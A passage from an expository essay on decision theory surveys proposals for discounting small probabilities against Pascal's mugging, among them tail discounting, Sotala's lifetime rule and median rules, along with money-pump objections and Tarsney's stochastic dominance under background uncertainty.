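The full expected value is 3,004.6, and nearly all of it comes from the top prize of a million. If that prize were 10¹⁸ instead, the full expected value would rise to about 3 × 10¹⁵, but the trimmed value would still be 24.4.

This also solves the problem of the million prizes. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the agent trims the ten smallest prizes and the ten largest, and the rest still average about 500,000 units. It also doesn't matter how finely anyone describes ten happy years, because small variations sit next to each other in the ranking and the agent trims only the ends. Beckstead and Thomas add that one can treat the rule as an extreme case of Buchak's risk-weighted theory, so some of the arguments for that theory also support the rule.

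Kosonen notes that, oddly, an agent that uses tail discounting still counts the mugger's reward if it already has a reasonable chance of going to heaven, because outcomes at least as good as that reward are then not rare for it. Tail discounting also violates the independence axiom, which exposes the agent to a money pump.

### Just above and just below the line

If the top prize in the table had a probability of 1.1 per cent, 0.1 percentage points would remain after trimming, and the value of the prospect would grow without limit as the prize grew. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point with a threshold of 0.00001. If utility is unbounded, any sure payoff, however good, is worse than a 0.000011 chance of some larger one. But taking that gamble is no more sensible than taking one with a probability of 0.00001. They conclude that no threshold rules out all the objectionable long shots and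 nothing else.

The agent has the opposite problem when two probabilities lie on either side of the threshold. Suppose one option would create 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability one trillionth of a percentage point below the threshold, and another would create a single life with a probability one trillionth of a point above it. The agent must not prefer the 10⁸⁰ lives. Beckstead and Thomas call this threshold timidity, and consider it stronger and stranger than the timidity that comes with a ceiling on utility. The version for harms is even harder to accept, because the agent would rather impose a risk of 10⁸⁰ miserable lives just below the threshold than a risk of one miserable life just above it.

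*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum essay replying to work published in 2025, defends the rule against these objections. It proposes that the weight of a probability should fall smoothly to zero at the threshold, so that chances just above it count for almost nothing. The author accepts that any chance above the threshold still outweighs any chance below it, and calls this "more of a feature than a bug", since someone who thinks sufficiently remote chances are worthless should want that result.

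Smoothing makes the agent less willing to make sacrifices for chances near the threshold, but it does not answer Beckstead and Thomas's argument. Trimming is already smooth in this sense, because it gives a prize with a probability of 1.1 per cent a weight of only 0.1 per cent. A large enough payoff with any weight above zero still beats any sure thing.

Another suggestion is that the threshold is vague, as the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable long shots seems to be. Kosonen thinks this might reduce the problem, as do Beckstead and Thomas. The agent would at least not attach enormous importance to a difference of a trillionth of a percentage point. But if the vague region runs from one in a million to one in 100,000, a chance of one in 90,000 is definitely above it, and for any sure good, some finite prize at those odds is still better.

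### Ignoring what one knows to be false

The philosopher Frank Hong defends a version that uses knowledge, rather than a numerical threshold, to decide which possibilities to ignore. The agent assumes that everything it knows is true and maximises expected utility on that basis. Pascal surely knows that the mugger will not give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so he can ignore that possibility. If the sky opened, he might no longer know this, and he would have to consider the offer again.

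This explains better than an arbitrary threshold does why the agent ignores the mugger. But many philosophers deny that you can know your lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds. If they are right, the agent doesn't know that a coin won't land tails fifty times in a row, and the St Petersburg gamble keeps its infinite expected utility. If instead a high enough probability is sufficient for knowledge, the agent knows of each of the million prizes that it won't win that one, so it ignores them all, as it did with naive discounting.

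Learning something new can also make you lose knowledge you had relied on to ignore a possibility. In Kosonen's example, ticket A pays a great prize for guessing all seven lottery numbers, and ticket B pays a modest one for guessing at least five. You know that A will lose, but you don't know that B will, so you prefer B. If you then learned that you had five numbers right, you would no longer know that A had lost, and you would swap B for A. Since you now regard A as worthless, you would pay today to stop anyone from offering you that swap. Kosonen points out that you might avoid this problem if knowing something always means knowing that you know it, because you then cannot know that A will lose while being unsure whether you will still know it tomorrow. But few people know things that securely, and an agent that needed such secure knowledge to ignore a possibility could seldom ignore any.

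### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that these difficulties arise for every version of discounting. Some lotteries, like the one with a million prizes, consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore. Anyone who wants to discount small probabilities therefore needs a procedure for separating the harmless cases from the mugger's. Cibinel claims that any such procedure leads either to fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected utility theory or to cyclic preferences.

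The forum essay shows how hard it is to find a procedure for ignoring small probabilities. The first one it considers merges improbable outcomes until their combined probability reaches a threshold, which is one in a million in the essay's example. Suppose an agent can have 1 unit for certain, or a gamble with a 1 in 1.5 million chance of 10 million units and an equal chance of 1 unit. Each prize alone is too improbable to count. Merged, they become a 1 in 750,000 chance of about 5 million units, which is worth about 6.7 units. The agent therefore takes the gamble only because of the 1-unit prize, which adds almost nothing to the gamble's expected value.

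The essay therefore lets the agent merge only payoffs of similar size, for example those within a factor of ten of each other. This excludes the gamble but still lets prizes of 9 million and 10 million count together. Its author admits that the method fails for two million equally likely payoffs, each 100 times as large as the one before. No two are close enough to merge, so the agent ignores them all. The author replies that no theory gives a sensible answer in such a case.

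Tail discounting does give an answer there, but not a reassuring one. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent trims the two largest payoffs and the two smallest. About 99 per cent of the remaining value then comes from the third-largest payoff, even though its probability, 1 in 2 million, is below the threshold.

Tarsney develops the charge of fanaticism for more familiar cases, in which the probabilities are moderate and only the *difference* between them is tiny. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, imagines a choice between a malaria charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives and research on a mythical substance, which has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. Tail discounting favours the charity. But if humanity already had an even chance of a future with 10²⁷ lives, and the research would raise that chance by 10⁻¹⁸, neither outcome would be in a tail. An agent who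 discounts tails would then value the research at about a billion lives and fund it, as an expected-utility maximiser would. Tarsney argues that most real decisions of this kind resemble the second case. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's moderate chance of winning.

The agent could respond by ignoring very small differences in probability as well. Tarsney constructs a rule that does this, called quantile discounting. The agent compares two prospects percentile by percentile, from their worst outcomes to their best, and chooses the one that is better at nearly all of them, however much worse it is at the rest. This rule refuses to fund the research. But it also leads to a cycle, which is easiest to see if the agent ignores differences of up to 1/4 and each column has a probability of 1/4:

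| Prospect | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P₁ | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P₂ | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P₄ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At each step from P₀ to P₄, three columns improve by 1 and the other gets worse by 4. The agent ignores the column that gets worse, so it prefers each prospect to the one before. But P₀ gives 5 for certain and P₄ gives 4 for certain, so the agent also prefers P₀ to P₄.

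A lower threshold only makes the cycle longer. An agent that ignores differences of 1 in 100,000 can start with 100,001 units for certain and make 100,000 trades. Each trade adds one unit on all but one of 100,000 equally likely tickets and takes away 100,000 units on the other. At the end the agent has 100,000 units for certain. Besides the rule itself, the argument assumes only that every outcome could be slightly better, that a better outcome for certain beats a worse one for certain, and that preferences are not cyclic. Tarsney grants that a longer cycle makes the problem less severe, since an agent that ignores only differences below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps. He still considers cyclic preferences a very serious drawback.

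Smith suggests that the threshold may differ between situations, but Cibinel argues that this brings back either the fanatical verdicts or the cycles. He concludes that, unless someone finds a general framework that justifies the rule, we must accept the drawbacks of fanaticism or question whether a normative theory of decision is possible.

Tarsney's own, more modest proposal is that an agent may have no preference between a sure improvement and a tiny shift in the probability of something enormous. It can then choose either, provided that it treats each choice as a commitment. An agent that has traded P₀ for P₁, P₁ for P₂ and P₂ for P₃ has committed itself to ranking P₃ at least as high as P₀. Since P₀ is better than P₄, it must refuse to trade P₃ for P₄. This avoids the cycle and the certain loss, but the agent can still end up almost certain to lose. In the version with 100,000 tickets,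 an agent that stops one trade before the end has a 1 in 100,000 chance of 200,000 units. Otherwise it has 99,999, two fewer than it started with.

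## Small probabilities across many decisions

A driver who ignores small probabilities may take a large risk without ever deciding to. Suppose the driver's threshold is one in a million, and a seat belt saves the driver's life on one trip in ten million. On any single trip the belt is worth nothing to this driver, so even two seconds' effort is too much, and the same holds on every later trip. In the article *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, the psychologist Paul Slovic puts the number of car trips in a lifetime at about 50,000. The chance that a belt would save the driver on at least one of them is

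1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^50,000 ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 per cent, which is 5,000 times the threshold. The driver would take a risk of that size seriously, but no single trip presents it.

Real drivers seem to reason in a similar way. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, estimated from American figures of the 1960s and 1970s that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, the risks are about 1 per cent and 33 per cent. Only four of the 41 people shown the single-trip figures expected to change their habits, while 39 per cent of the 38 others shown the lifetime figures expected to wear belts more often. Each group also read a statement arguing for the matching conclusion, so the figures alone may not explain the difference.

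### From single trips to policies

Dividing the journey more finely makes the problem worse. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* considers a 500-mile drive with about a one in a million chance of death. A driver who thinks that risk is just large enough to count will buckle up for the whole drive, but not for any of 500 one-mile drives along the same road. Lowering the threshold does not remove the contradiction, because one can divide the road into even shorter pieces.

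The essay's remedy is to add up the risks before discounting. The driver chooses a policy for a lifetime of driving, and the total risk is far above any sensible threshold. Monton and Smith, who revived probability discounting, also hold that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together.

This works if the only policies are "always" and "never". But "always, except tonight" differs from "always" by one chance in ten million, which the driver ignores. The driver therefore makes the exception tonight, and has the same reason to make it tomorrow. A commenter on the essay answers that anyone who talks themselves out of wearing a seat belt once can expect to do so again by the same argument, so tonight's decision puts many later trips at risk. This is sound advice for people with habits, but an agent whose choice tonight did not affect its later choices would have to commit itself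 to the policy instead. Kosonen notes that Monton and Smith's approach assumes rational agents can do this.

An expected-utility maximiser doesn't need to group its decisions. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so 50,000 trips at an expected two minutes of life each total 100,000 minutes however the driver groups them.

### How long is the long run?

The long-run argument for maximising expected utility also appeals to many decisions taken together. It needs enough independent gambles for the average gain to settle near the expected gain, and how many that takes depends on the chance of success. To be 95 per cent sure that the number of successes is within a tenth of its expected value, an agent needs roughly this many attempts:

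| Chance of success | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 400 |
| 1 in 100 | 38,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.8 billion |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |

A driver makes 50,000 trips, so about 77,000 drivers would have to pool their trips to reach the 3.8 billion needed to make the number of lives saved this predictable. The argument therefore supports a seat-belt law better than one person's decision to buckle up. An individual can extend it by also counting precautions against fires, falls and infections, since the chance that at least one precaution will matter is much higher.

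Such pooling does not help Bostrom's Pascal, whose odds are in the last row. Monton's 2019 paper *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* objects that expected-utility maximisers in such situations will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

### Less than once in a lifetime

If expected utility is justified by its results in the long run, perhaps an agent should ignore probabilities so small that the outcome is unlikely to happen even once in its lifetime. Sotala (2015) bases a threshold on this idea in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*. He imagines an offer to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, with a probability of 10⁻²¹ that the offer is genuine. Someone who accepted one such offer every second for sixty years would accept about 1.9 billion, and the chance that none of them was genuine would be 0.999999999998.

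Sotala's first rule is to ignore a probability p if

(number of deals with that probability you can make in your life) × p < 1

In his example, an agent has 1,000 units of time and three possible actions:

| Action | Time per attempt | Chance of success | Expected utility per attempt | Expected successes | Value of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 10⁻¹⁴ | unimaginably large | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |
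| C | 5 | 1/100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

The agent chooses C, although it has a 13 per cent chance of 200 failures in a row.

This version of the rule fails for seat belts. Wearing one is expected to save the driver's life 0.005 times over a lifetime, which is below the cut-off of 1, so a driver following the rule ignores the benefit even when judging all 50,000 trips together. Sotala admits that the cut-off is probably too high for this reason and suggests a lower one that depends on the agent's attitude to risk, but he could not find an objective way to set it. A commenter replied that choosing a lower number would just be defining the mugger away by fiat.

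The same commenter asked which risks should be grouped together. Suppose that unhealthy food adds a one in a million chance of each of a million diseases. The agent would ignore each disease on its own, but the chance of getting at least one is about 63 per cent if they are independent. Whether the agent avoids unhealthy food therefore depends on whether it treats the diseases as separate risks or as one.

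Another of the commenter's examples is an "inverse lottery". Each of 10,000 people receives a dollar, except one chosen at random, who must pay $20,000. Anyone who ignores a one-in-10,000 risk will play, and the organiser makes $10,001 each time.

The cut-off also creates a sharp jump. If you expect to live for 80 years, you ignore a catastrophe that strikes every 80.01 years on average but devote your life to preventing one that strikes every 79.99 years. Allowing for uncertainty about how long you will live makes the jump less abrupt. Another reader considered reducing the weight gradually between one expected occurrence per lifetime and a hundredth of one, but saw that an enormous loss would outweigh the reduction until almost the end of that range. This would only move the jump from once in 80 years to once in 8,000, and the reader concluded that bounded utility was probably necessary.

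### Maximising the median

Another suggestion in the comments was to choose the threshold that gives the best median outcome. The median is the result that the agent has an even chance of matching or beating. A policy of paying muggers almost certainly leaves the agent poorer, so its median outcome is worse than that of refusing.

This removes the arbitrary cut-off, but the new one is awkwardly placed. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and has a 1 per cent chance of winning $200. If you buy 68 tickets, you will more likely than not win nothing, so your median result is a loss of $68. With 69, the chance of at least one win just passes one half, and the median becomes a gain of $131. In general, a chance p of success starts to affect the median after about 0.69/p attempts. The rule is therefore close to Sotala's, with 0.69 in place of 1.

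For the seat belt, 0.69/p is 6.9 million trips, or nearly 140 lifetimes. The same problem arises for fire insurance. A household with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire each year has about a 5 per cent chance of one in fifty years, so its median future contains no fire, and paying premiums only leaves the household poorer in that future.

Considering all of life's uncertainties together improves these results. If the household's fortunes vary widely for other reasons, a 5 per cent chance of ruin moves its median down to what would otherwise have been about the 47th percentile, so the household would pay something to avoid the risk. But median rules still take hardly any account of how bad a disaster is. The household would pay no more to prevent a fire that destroyed the house and killed everyone than one that only destroyed the house, provided that either would leave it in the worse half of its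 possible futures.

### Many people, each with a negligible part

Small risks also accumulate across people. Kosonen describes a man who fires into the air at a celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is negligible, although it will probably hit someone. Suppose instead that ten million people each fire one shot, and each shot has a one in two million chance of killing somebody. If they all ignore chances below one in a million, nobody has a reason not to shoot, and about five people die.

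Her companion case concerns an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless a defence system stops it. There are ten million systems, each with the same one-in-two-million chance of success, and using one requires a small sacrifice. If all of them are used, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent. But every operator ignores their own system's tiny chance, so none of them tries and the asteroid hits. Expected-utility maximisers would try, because a tiny chance of saving the world is worth a small sacrifice.

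To avoid this too, agents who discount small probabilities have to ask whether the *group* has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Kosonen considers several justifications for doing so. Groups may have reasons of their own, which give each member a reason to do their part. An act may also help to bring about a result that would have happened without it. Rule consequentialists would follow the rule whose general acceptance has the best results. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by the outcomes one should expect given that one performs it, can also recommend trying if the agent's choice is good evidence of what similar agents will do.

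Whatever its justification, this approach makes what an agent should do depend on whether strangers face similar choices. An operator should let the asteroid come if hers is the only defence system on Earth, but try to stop it if there are enough other operators. It is also unclear whom the group should include. Kosonen imagines many planets, each with its own asteroid and a single defence system. If the operators ignore one another, every planet will probably be destroyed, though at least one could have survived. If they count one another, their decisions depend on events in distant galaxies, and in a large enough universe they may hardly ever discount small probabilities.

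### Does the mugger come back?

Adding up chances before discounting them also helps the mugger. In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives the mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, and Monton's threshold is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If Pascal expects to meet six such muggers in his life, and their honesty is independent, the chance that at least one will deliver is above the threshold. If he judges the six offers together, he should therefore pay them all. A threshold of one in a million would require ten billion muggers, but with that threshold, seat belts are worth wearing only if the risks of many trips are grouped together.

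Sotala's rule has the same weakness. An agent that can make one deal every second reaches 10¹⁶ deals after about 317 million years, and from then on an offer with Bostrom's odds counts in full. Ten billion people each making one deal a second would reach that number in under two weeks. Sotala thinks it reasonable for someone in constant danger to ignore speculative long shots that a person with a long life ahead might consider. But he also notes that a gamble can be bad for an individual and good for their genes, and asks whose lifetime the rule should use. One reader proposed the usable lifespan of the universe.

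The agent's best reply is to deny that the chances are independent. Kosonen imagines a googolplex of people who all face the same mugger. The mugger either has magical powers or doesn't, so the chance that anyone receives the reward stays tiny however many people pay, and they should all refuse. The reply also works for different muggers if Pascal mainly doubts that such magic exists at all, but it fails if he thinks honest wizards exist and are merely rare.

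### The Independence Money Pump

A trader who combines different gambles can still exploit an agent that judges similar choices together. Every version of discounting that Kosonen examines violates the independence axiom, because mixing a gamble with a chance of getting nothing can push its probabilities below the threshold, and a trader can use this violation to construct a money pump.

Her argument uses general probabilities, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and utility equals dollars. The agent holds a ticket with a 2 per cent chance of winning $100 and knows everything the trader will offer.

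- *Node 1.* Before the draw, the trader asks for 50 cents to go away and make no further offers.
  - If the agent pays, it ends up with $99.50 if the ticket wins (2 per cent) and loses 50 cents otherwise (98 per cent).
  - If the agent refuses, the draw takes place. If the ticket loses, the agent gets nothing. If it wins, the agent moves to node 2.
- *Node 2.* The trader offers to swap the $100 for a 40 per cent chance of $1,000.

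The agent therefore has three possible plans:

| Plan | Ticket wins (2%) | Ticket loses (98%) | Value with discounting | Full expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $99.50 | −$0.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Refuse, then keep | $100 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| Refuse, then swap | 40% chance of $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $8 |

An agent with foresight reasons backward from node 2. There, a 40 per cent chance of $1,000 is worth $400, so it would swap. Refusing to pay at node 1 therefore amounts to choosing the third plan. At node 1, that plan has only a 0.8 per cent chance of winning anything, which the agent ignores, so it pays the 50 cents. Refusing both offers would have left it 50 cents better off whether the ticket won or lost. An expected-utility maximiser refuses to pay and plans to swap if the ticket wins.

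### Three ways to avoid paying

A *myopic* agent takes whatever looks best at each step and disregards its later choices. It values its ticket at $2, refuses to pay, and swaps if it wins. This defeats the trader, but the trader can reverse the order so that the agent starts with the 0.8 per cent chance of $1,000, which it considers worthless. The agent pays 50 cents to exchange this for the 2 per cent chance of $100 and, if that ticket wins, swaps the $100 for a 40 per cent chance of $1,000. It has then paid 50 cents to end up with the gamble it started with.

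A myopic agent can also end up accepting a long shot it meant to ignore. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is just under 1 per cent. The agent risks a cent for a 1 per cent chance of $10. If it wins, it gives up the $10 for a 1 per cent chance of $10,000, and if it wins again, it gives that up for a 1 per cent chance of $10 million. Together, these choices give it a one in a million chance of the last prize. A mugger could use a similar series of gambles to get the agent to accept his offer.

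*Resolute choice.* A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it unless something unexpected happens. It decides at the start to keep the $100, refuses both offers and loses nothing. Turning down a good gamble at node 2 is odd but tolerable. Kosonen's objection comes from a version with a possible disaster:

| Plan | 0.98% | 1.02% | 98% | Value with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, then keep | Disaster | $1 | $1 | $1 |
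| Refuse, then swap | $0 | $0 | $1 | $0.98 |

The agent begins with the gamble in the first row. At node 1, the trader asks for one cent in return for making no further offers. If the agent refuses, it has a 2 per cent chance of reaching node 2, where it can keep a 49 per cent chance of disaster (and otherwise a dollar) or swap it for a payoff of zero. It would swap, so at node 1 it values paying at 99 cents and refusing at 98 cents, and it pays. A resolute agent avoids paying by planning to keep the gamble. If it reaches node 2, it must accept a 49 per cent chance of disaster for the sake of a dollar, however terrible the disaster is. Kosonen writes that "no reasonable theory recommends making this choice."

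This also weakens the earlier defence of seat belts. The driver who avoids exceptions by binding himself to a policy relies on the same ability to commit, which here leads to disaster. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), grants that nobody can exploit a resolute agent but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality governs each action separately.

*Self-regulation.* A self-regulating agent avoids any step that could lead, through choices it would find acceptable at the time, to a plan it would not choose from the full list. In the first money pump, it would choose the plan of refusing and then keeping the $100. But paying leads to the first plan and refusing leads to the third, so self-regulation rules out both steps and gives no guidance.

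Kosonen tries a narrower principle, which forbids only paying for a plan that one could have for free. The agent then refuses to pay the trader, and it can still swap away the chance of disaster at node 2. The trader responds by offering a choice of prices. The agent starts with the 0.8 per cent chance of $1,000 and can exchange it for the 2 per cent chance of $100 for either 50 cents or a dollar. The trader will later offer the tempting swap only if the agent pays 50 cents. The agent knows that it would accept the swap, so it pays the dollar.

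A rule that forbids any plan the agent could have had for less money closes this gap, and the agent keeps its original ticket. But the agent values that ticket less than the dollar plan it has just rejected, and Kosonen finds it hard to see why rationality would forbid the better plan and allow the worse one. The trader can also avoid the rule by changing the probabilities very slightly, so that no cheaper plan is exactly the same as the one he is selling.

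### How serious is the threat?

A defender can say that the agent never had the option of refusing and then keeping the $100, since it knew it would swap, so paying was its best available option. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) answers this kind of objection by distinguishing the choice from the preferences behind it. Paying may be rational given those preferences, but they prevent the agent from following the better plan. Rabinowicz questions whether an agent that is open to exploitation must be irrational.

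Kosonen concludes that the Independence Money Pump greatly undermines discounting. In a related scheme, which exploits the continuity axiom, the agent pays a fixed sum to raise a probability from just below the threshold to just above it. This scheme worries her less because the agent gets at least a little for its money.

The threat is smaller in practice if the threshold is low. With Monton's threshold, a ticket with twice the threshold probability would need a prize of $2 quadrillion to be worth $2, and no trader could pay that. This protects the agent's savings, but it does not resolve the disaster case, which Kosonen considers damaging even if exploitation proves nothing. Before the draw, the agent would lock in the 49 per cent chance of disaster if it could, which is a bad decision even if no trader profits from it.

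Alexander Pruss (2023) reaches a similar result without a series of trades. An agent that ignores tiny probabilities can be required to refuse a terrible deal but accept a tiny chance of it. Pruss argues that reducing the weight of small probabilities gradually doesn't help, because any reasonable rule that completely ignores chances below some level, but not those above it, will produce such a case.

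## Stochastic dominance under background uncertainty

Rules that ignore small probabilities still rank almost every pair of options, and some of those rankings are bad. *Exceeding Expectations* proposes a much less demanding rule, under which an agent may choose any option unless another available option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Tarsney argues that this weak rule becomes much stronger once the agent accounts for its uncertainty about the rest of the world, so that it requires most sensible gambles but still lets the agent refuse the mugger.

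### What dominance rules out

Suppose you can have one of two free tickets for the toss of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails | Chance of at least $1 | Chance of at least $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $1 | $0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ticket B | $0 | $2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

B dominates A, even though A pays more if the coin lands heads. Heads and tails are equally likely, so we can swap B's two payoffs without changing its value. B then pays at least as much as A however the coin lands. If you might choose A in the hope of winning some amount, such as a dollar, B gives you at least as good a chance of winning that much or more.

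Hardly anyone in decision theory defends choosing a dominated option. An expected-utility maximiser never chooses one if it prefers larger payoffs and its expected utilities are finite. But if one option does not dominate another, some utility function that increases with the payoff will favour the second. A rule that forbids only dominated options therefore permits almost any attitude to risk. It permits choosing a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001 lives over saving 1,000 for certain, because only the gamble can save 1,001. It also permits a driver to leave off the seat belt, because that gives the best chance of the best outcome, surviving and saving two seconds.

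### Adding the rest of the world

An agent that cares about the total value in the world has to add the value its choice produces to the value of everything its choice does not affect, called the background. The agent does not know how large the background is, and Tarsney assumes that it is independent of what the agent chooses and of how any gamble turns out.

His simplest example is a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. The alternative is to do nothing. Considered alone, neither option dominates. Now measure the background in lives and pick any level x for the world's total. The gamble affects whether the total reaches x in only two cases:

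- It succeeds, and the background was short of x by two lives or less.
- It fails, and the background was above x by less than one life, or exactly at x.

Because success and failure are equally likely, the gamble improves the chance of reaching x if the background is more likely to lie in the two-life stretch below x than in the one-life stretch above it. When the agent's uncertainty covers millions of lives, neighbouring stretches of equal length have almost the same probability, so a stretch twice as long is about twice as likely. If the gamble improves the chance of reaching x for every x, it dominates doing nothing.

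The comparison is hardest to satisfy far below the centre of the distribution, where higher values are more probable than lower ones. It fails if the background has a worst possible value, because a failed gamble could push the total below that value and doing nothing could not. It also fails if the background is normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, the gamble improves the chance of reaching every level down to about 481 standard deviations below the centre, but worsens it further down. Dominance requires the gamble to do at least as well at every level, so these lower levels rule it out, even though the chance that the background is that low is less than 1 in 10 to the power 50,000.

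Tarsney's results require tails that are exponential or heavier, which means roughly that the density never shrinks by more than a fixed factor from one unit to the next. The Laplace distribution has the lightest tails that qualify. Its density falls by a factor of about 2.718 for every s units from the centre. His first theorem says that a gamble dominates if the ratio of its expected gains to its expected losses is greater than the largest factor by which the density can change across the range of payoffs. In the example the ratio is 2 and the range is three lives, so a Laplace background with a scale s of 4.4 lives is enough. As s grows, the density flattens, and the ranking by dominance approaches the ranking by expected value.

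Very little extra weight in the tails of the background can be enough to produce dominance. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, consider an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. They construct a background that makes this gamble dominate refusing it. The background is 99 per cent a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500, and the remaining 1 per cent supplies the heavy tails. Its overall standard deviation is only $3,525, which they consider plausible for someone exposed to unemployment or changing house prices. However, the shape of both tails can matter. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) finds that a heavy left tail alone does not guarantee that, of two gambles, the one with the higher average dominates.

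This sensitivity is awkward for a rule meant to keep tiny probabilities from determining what agents should do, since an ordinary choice can depend on the shape of the background distribution at values the world will almost certainly never reach. Tarsney's best answer is that an agent unsure which distribution is right should mix the candidates. Far enough from the centre, the heaviest-tailed candidate outweighs all the others, so the mixture has heavy tails if that candidate gets any positive probability.

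### Why the mugger's offer need not dominate

Suppose that paying the mugger costs 1 unit, and that with probability p it leaves the agent R units ahead instead. For any level x, paying has two effects:

- It raises the chance of reaching x by p × (the probability that the background is short of x by R or less).
- It lowers that chance by (1 − p) × (the probability that the background is at x or less than 1 unit above it).

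The mugger's offer raises the probability of reaching any given level by at most p, however much the mugger promises. Giving up the payment lowers that probability by an amount that depends on the background and the cost of paying, and near the centre of the distribution this amount is a fixed positive number. If p is small enough, paying therefore makes the agent less likely to reach some levels, so it does not stochastically dominate refusing.

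For a Laplace background with scale s, paying dominates refusing exactly when

p × (1 − e^(−R/s)) ≥ (1 − p) × (e^(1/s) − 1)

With s at 1,000 units, the probabilities are:

| Net prize R | Paying has higher expected value above | Paying dominates from |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.09% | 9.14% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1.04% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶% | 0.10% |

For small prizes, the rule is almost as strict as expected value maximization. The required probability never falls below 1 − e^(−1/s), or about 1/s, so raising the prize makes no practical difference once it is many times larger than s. With this background uncertainty, someone who gives the mugger a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion is permitted to keep the wallet, whatever he promises.

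The probability only has to stay below the threshold. It doesn't have to fall in proportion to the promised payoff, as it would under a leverage penalty. The result also holds when the background has heavier tails. In one of Tarsney's examples, a gamble has an even chance of causing one death and a small chance of saving 2,000 lives. Its expected value is positive once that small chance exceeds 0.025 per cent. It dominates doing nothing above about 0.30 per cent with a Laplace background, and above about 0.95 per cent with a much heavier-tailed Cauchy background that has the same 95 per cent range.

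### How much uncertainty is there?

A threshold that follows from the agent's own uncertainty is less arbitrary than one chosen by hand, but it also moves with that uncertainty. Tarsney measures the spread of the background by its interquartile range, the width of the interval that contains the middle half of the probability. A long shot can dominate a certain benefit only if its probability is above roughly

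certain benefit / interquartile range

For an agent that counts everyone's welfare, *Exceeding Expectations* puts the range of background uncertainty at a billion lives or more. Nobody knows how many sentient creatures have lived on Earth, whether their lives were good on the whole, or how many live elsewhere. Physicists know of no upper limit on the size of the universe. One prior from cosmology gives a universe of volume V a probability density proportional to V^(−5/3), which has a far heavier tail than an exponential distribution.

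With this much background uncertainty, stochastic dominance requires the agent to wear a seat belt. Forty years of life is tiny compared with uncertainty on the scale of a billion lives, so the rule nearly agrees with expected value, by which two minutes of expected life outweigh two seconds of effort.

Pascal's grounds for refusing are less secure. Suppose a happy life lasts 25,000 days, the wallet is worth one day, and Pascal counts everyone's welfare. If his background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with an interquartile range of a billion lives, paying can dominate only if the probability that the mugger is honest is above about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is over 500 times lower, so he may refuse. If the range is a trillion lives, the threshold falls to about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and Bostrom's offer of 10¹⁸ happy days dominates keeping the wallet, so Pascal must pay.

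A trillion is a reasonable figure. Tarsney estimates that more than 10²¹ vertebrates have lived on Earth. Even if the welfare of each mattered only a billionth as much as a human being's, doubt about whether their lives were good or bad would be equivalent to doubt about roughly a trillion human lives. Pomatto and colleagues prove more generally that for any two gambles with different finite averages, some independent background makes the one with the higher average dominate. A long shot with the higher average is therefore required against some backgrounds, however unlikely it is to succeed.

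Tarsney accepts this. If a gamble that looks Pascalian turns out to be dominant, he would call that "an unexpected and practically important discovery", because the case against dominated options is stronger than our intuitions about long shots. He reasons the same way about a choice between saving 100 lives for certain and reducing the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. If survival could lead to 10⁵² future lives, reducing the risk probably dominates once the interquartile range is well above 10¹¹ lives. For a reduction of only 10⁻³⁰, he thinks it more plausible that the agent is permitted to save the 100. His reply is consistent, but it leaves no guarantee that the rule will permit an agent to refuse to pay the mugger.

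Tarsney thinks that even an agent who cares only about its own life is uncertain enough about its future welfare, compared with what most choices can change, for his results to apply. But this background uncertainty must have no limit in either direction, so the agent has to give some probability to thousands of years of happiness and to thousands of years of misery. He defends this by arguing that only impossibilities, and perhaps things that observation has contradicted, should get a probability of zero, a view he admits is controversial. If the agent instead limits how good or bad its life could be, the rule again permits it not to wear a seat belt.

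### Should distant lives affect the choice?

On this view, whether you may refuse a gamble on Earth depends on your uncertainty about creatures in galaxies you can never reach, which is strange. Tarsney answers with the case of Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise none. Tarsney thinks either choice is permissible.

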